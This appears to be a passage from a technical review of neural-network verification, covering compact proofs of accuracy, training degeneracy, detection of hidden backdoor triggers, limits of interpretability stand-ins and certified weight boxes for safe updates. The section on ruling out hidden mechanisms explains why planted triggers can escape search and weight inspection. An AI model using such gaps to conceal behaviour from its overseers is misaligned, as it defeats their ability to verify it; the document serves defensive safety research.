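If training reaches the same kind of solution almost every time, the other solutions with equal scores hardly matter. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers from different random starts to output the largest of four numbers. All 151 learned to attend more to larger numbers and copy the number that received the most attention.

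Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found training less consistent in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, where they trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects. Average accuracy over all possible inputs was 100%, but about 45 of the networks departed in identifiable ways from the mechanism that explained the rest. Training had produced the same function in the networks but not always the same mechanism, which is reassuring for the first claim but not for the second.

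Training can also consistently favour the wrong solution. Most of the bracket networks learned to count, but their designers could equally have wanted them to check the nesting. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that training might settle on a simple shortcut that satisfies most of a detailed specification of human values, because a Bayesian learner can prefer a simple solution to a more accurate one.

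Their main evidence that ordinary training behaves similarly is a study by Carroll and colleagues of transformers learning linear regression. Training first approached a simpler solution that generalized, then moved to a more complex one that memorized. This supports the idea that training passes through simple solutions early. But because the simpler solution was the one that generalized, the study does not show that a preference for simplicity tends to be harmful.

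The reply is therefore strongest when developers can retrain a model many times and compare the results on inputs outside the usual tests. Agreement between runs would show that training favours one solution, but that solution might still not be the intended one. To the view that trial and error will remain sufficient, as it has been for improving AI so far, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer that steam engines became safe at high pressures only with a theory of heat. The analogy is a reason to want a theory, but it is not evidence about how often training goes wrong.

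### Compact proofs

A proof applies to the particular weights that training produced, so it doesn't require knowing which solution they implement. The simplest way to prove a property is to run the network on every possible input. If the input is four integers from 0 to 63, that means running about 16.8 million (64⁴) sequences. Nobody could do this for all possible text.

Gross and colleagues asked whether understanding the weights could replace most of this work. Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from the weights and a mathematical argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. They measured a proof's length by the number of operations the program performs. They wrote 102 programs and ran them on all 151 transformers, each with one layer, a single attention head and no MLP block. The table shows averages for four of the programs.

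| What the program checks | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| As above, but with small numbers grouped together | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The grouped version without one correction for related terms | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first. It uses the fact that an attention head mixes information from the numbers it reads. For example, the network must output 60 for the sequence 5, 60, 12, 30 if it outputs 60 for every sequence that ends in 30 and contains either only 60, 30 and 5 or only 60, 30 and 12. The program can therefore check the simpler sequences and skip the rest.

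The third proof also uses what the researchers learned about attention. Each number receives about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, so numbers far below the largest have little influence. To save time, the program groups these numbers together and assumes the worst about which of them appears, which weakens the guarantee.

A program has to make a worst-case assumption about anything it does not calculate. Suppose a network adds two terms, y and −y, where y is between 0 and 10. The sum is always zero, but a program that bounds the terms separately must allow for y = 0 in the first and y = 10 in the second, so it can guarantee only that the sum is at least −10. If it uses the fact that both terms depend on the same y, this error disappears. A correction of this kind accounts for the difference between 34.9% and 70.2% in the table.

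Small unexplained errors can also build up. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix in the attention calculation separately, every error was small, but the program had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way, which made the resulting guarantee worthless. In a deeper network, if each of ten layers could at worst double an error, the guarantee would have to allow for an error of 0.001 growing to about 1, even if the errors actually cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small, which would make the method hard to extend to large models.

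Compact proofs do not need a unique or even a correct explanation of the network, because a wrong explanation can weaken the guarantee but never make it false. A small network can have many competing explanations, and any of them that gives a strong guarantee will do. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to score any mechanistic explanation for both accuracy and simplicity.

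Ordinary interventions are a weaker test. Wu and colleagues repeated interventions that other researchers had used to support an earlier explanation of the rearrangement networks. The results seemed to support that explanation even on a network where it could not be true. When they turned the explanation into a proof, the guaranteed minimum accuracy was 0% for all 100 networks.

For safety, the guarantee's main weakness is that it covers only average accuracy. With a guarantee of 95.3%, the model could still fail on up to about 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences. That may be acceptable for a calculator, but an attacker could search for those failures. The property also needs a precise definition, and nobody has written down a formula for "refuses harmful requests" as they can for "outputs the largest number".

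### Extending compact proofs to other networks

Wu and colleagues' own explanation gave much better results. Their proof took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but 0% for about half. Many of the networks where it failed used a different mechanism. Networks that compute nearly the same function can therefore differ greatly in how easily a given method can prove anything about them. Degeneracy can affect whether anyone can prove the first claim with little computation, even though it does not affect whether the claim is true.

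The MLP block that Gross and colleagues left out is another obstacle. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that earlier work described this block by listing its output for every input, which is impossible for larger input sets and explains little. The paper instead interprets the MLP as approximating an integral, so the error can be bounded without a full list.

Researchers had to devise all of these proofs by hand for one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate a proof from a crosscoder, a tool that learns one shared list of features to describe activations in several layers. The proof follows the error from layer to layer:

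error after a layer ≤ K · (error before it) + new error

Here K is the most the layer can magnify a difference between two inputs. Much of the new error comes from superposition, because treating features one at a time in a proof introduces error when several affect the same neuron. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature accounted for 30% of the total feature influence on a neuron, on average. Adding a penalty to the crosscoder's training raised this to 60%, and the crosscoder reconstructed the activations almost as accurately.

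The resulting bounds are informative within a single MLP layer, but too loose to guarantee anything about the whole model. In principle, the method removes the need to write each proof by hand, but it doesn't keep errors from building up.

### Ruling out a hidden mechanism

A verifier can look for a hidden mechanism by searching for inputs that activate it. Wurm considers a trigger that is a fixed pattern in one part of the input, such as a small patch of an image, and that forces a particular output whatever the rest of the input contains. The verifier has to search over possible patterns and, for each one, check every way of filling in the rest. When each element of the pattern has a limited set of possible values, this problem is one level harder than ordinary verification. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no method can always solve it with a manageable number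 of ordinary safety checks.

Practical detection tools often speed up the search by letting each element of a possible trigger vary continuously. Wurm gives an example in which this causes a false alarm, because the search finds a "trigger" with an element halfway between on and off, while each element of a real pattern must be either on or off. Even a complete search rules out only the kind of trigger it covers. Wurm also notes cases from cryptographic theory in which no efficient inspection of the weights can reveal a planted behaviour.

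The alternative to searching is a complete account of what the weights do. In practice, researchers usually read features from a simpler network that imitates one layer of the model, so a safety claim based on those features depends on how good the imitation is. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested these simpler networks for five open models. In one experiment on GPT-2, they replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym, and in the worst layer only about 8 or 9 of the 20 strongest features stayed the same. Some of this change may come from GPT-2 itself rather than the imitation, since 21% of such replacements also changed its next-word prediction.

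Ladner and Althoff then calculated a guaranteed upper limit on the difference between a stand-in and the real layer, for every point in a region of activations around a sentence. In GPT-2, both this limit and the largest differences they found by direct attack rose in later layers, so loose proofs were not the only cause. Training one stand-in for this test reduced its limit by about 90%, but there were still only two or three of its 20 strongest features that they could prove would survive rewording.

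The method checks one layer at a time because current verifiers cannot handle the whole model. It compares outputs only within a chosen region of activations, so even a perfect match would not reveal a mechanism that is inactive throughout that region. For example, a stand-in that always outputs zero would perfectly match the network with weights (0, 100), and the match would not reveal the large weight.

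### Certifying a region of weights

Wurm shows that proving safety for a whole region of parameter settings is even harder than proving it for a single setting. In the network a·b·x with a = 2 and b = 3, the output is 6x, which is linear in the only unknown, x. If a and b can also vary, the output is a product of three unknowns, and each further layer adds another factor. For ReLU networks, proving that every setting in a box of weights is safe can be as hard as proving that a system of polynomial equations has no solution, and shrinking the box does not remove this difficulty.

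Wurm's proof uses networks in which some weights appear in more than one place, as in convolutional networks and in transformers, which apply the same weights at every position in a text. The difficulty for networks without shared weights is unknown.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, get around this difficulty by accepting a cautious answer. They give each weight an interval of permitted values, and together the intervals form a box around the trained setting. They enlarge the box while requiring that every setting inside it keep a chosen accuracy on the original task. They check this by carrying the intervals through the network. If a is between 1.9 and 2.1, b is between 2.9 and 3.1 and x is 2, then a·x is between 3.8 and 4.2, and the output b·a·x is between 11.02 and 13.02. Later training can use any data and any algorithm, as long as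 it moves any weight that leaves its interval back to the nearest permitted value.

A box contains few of the parameter settings that make a degenerate network compute the same function. An equal-sided box centered at (2, 3) can extend only about 0.1 in each direction before the product reaches 6.5, so almost all of the other settings that compute 6x lie outside it.

The largest box of weight intervals is not always the most useful. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that their method kept widening the intervals of weights that had little effect on the output, while the weights that mattered for the next task stayed almost fixed. In one test on handwritten digits, accuracy on the next task was 20%. Accuracy rose to 73% when they used sample data from that task to choose which weights to leave free and froze the other 82.5%.

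The networks are small. The largest one certified in full had two convolutional layers with eight channels each, followed by one dense layer. For the image classifier ResNet18, the certificate covers only the final layer. Other certificates cover classifiers for hate speech and for the sentiment of reviews, which read the outputs of large language models. In those experiments, only a single linear layer could change, and the language model stayed fixed.

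Extending the method to all the weights of a language model would be hard because the intervals become looser as networks get deeper and wider. In a deep network, the early layers may have almost no room to change. Gan and Isola found better-performing models after adding noise of 0.001 to each weight of a language model, so even a small box may contain models with noticeably different abilities.

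The guarantee covers average accuracy on data like the original test set, not every input. It includes a correction for the limited number of test examples, which is about 1.5 percentage points for 10,000 examples at 99% confidence. Like the projector and the hidden-state penalty, the box protects a model only while its provider runs the training.
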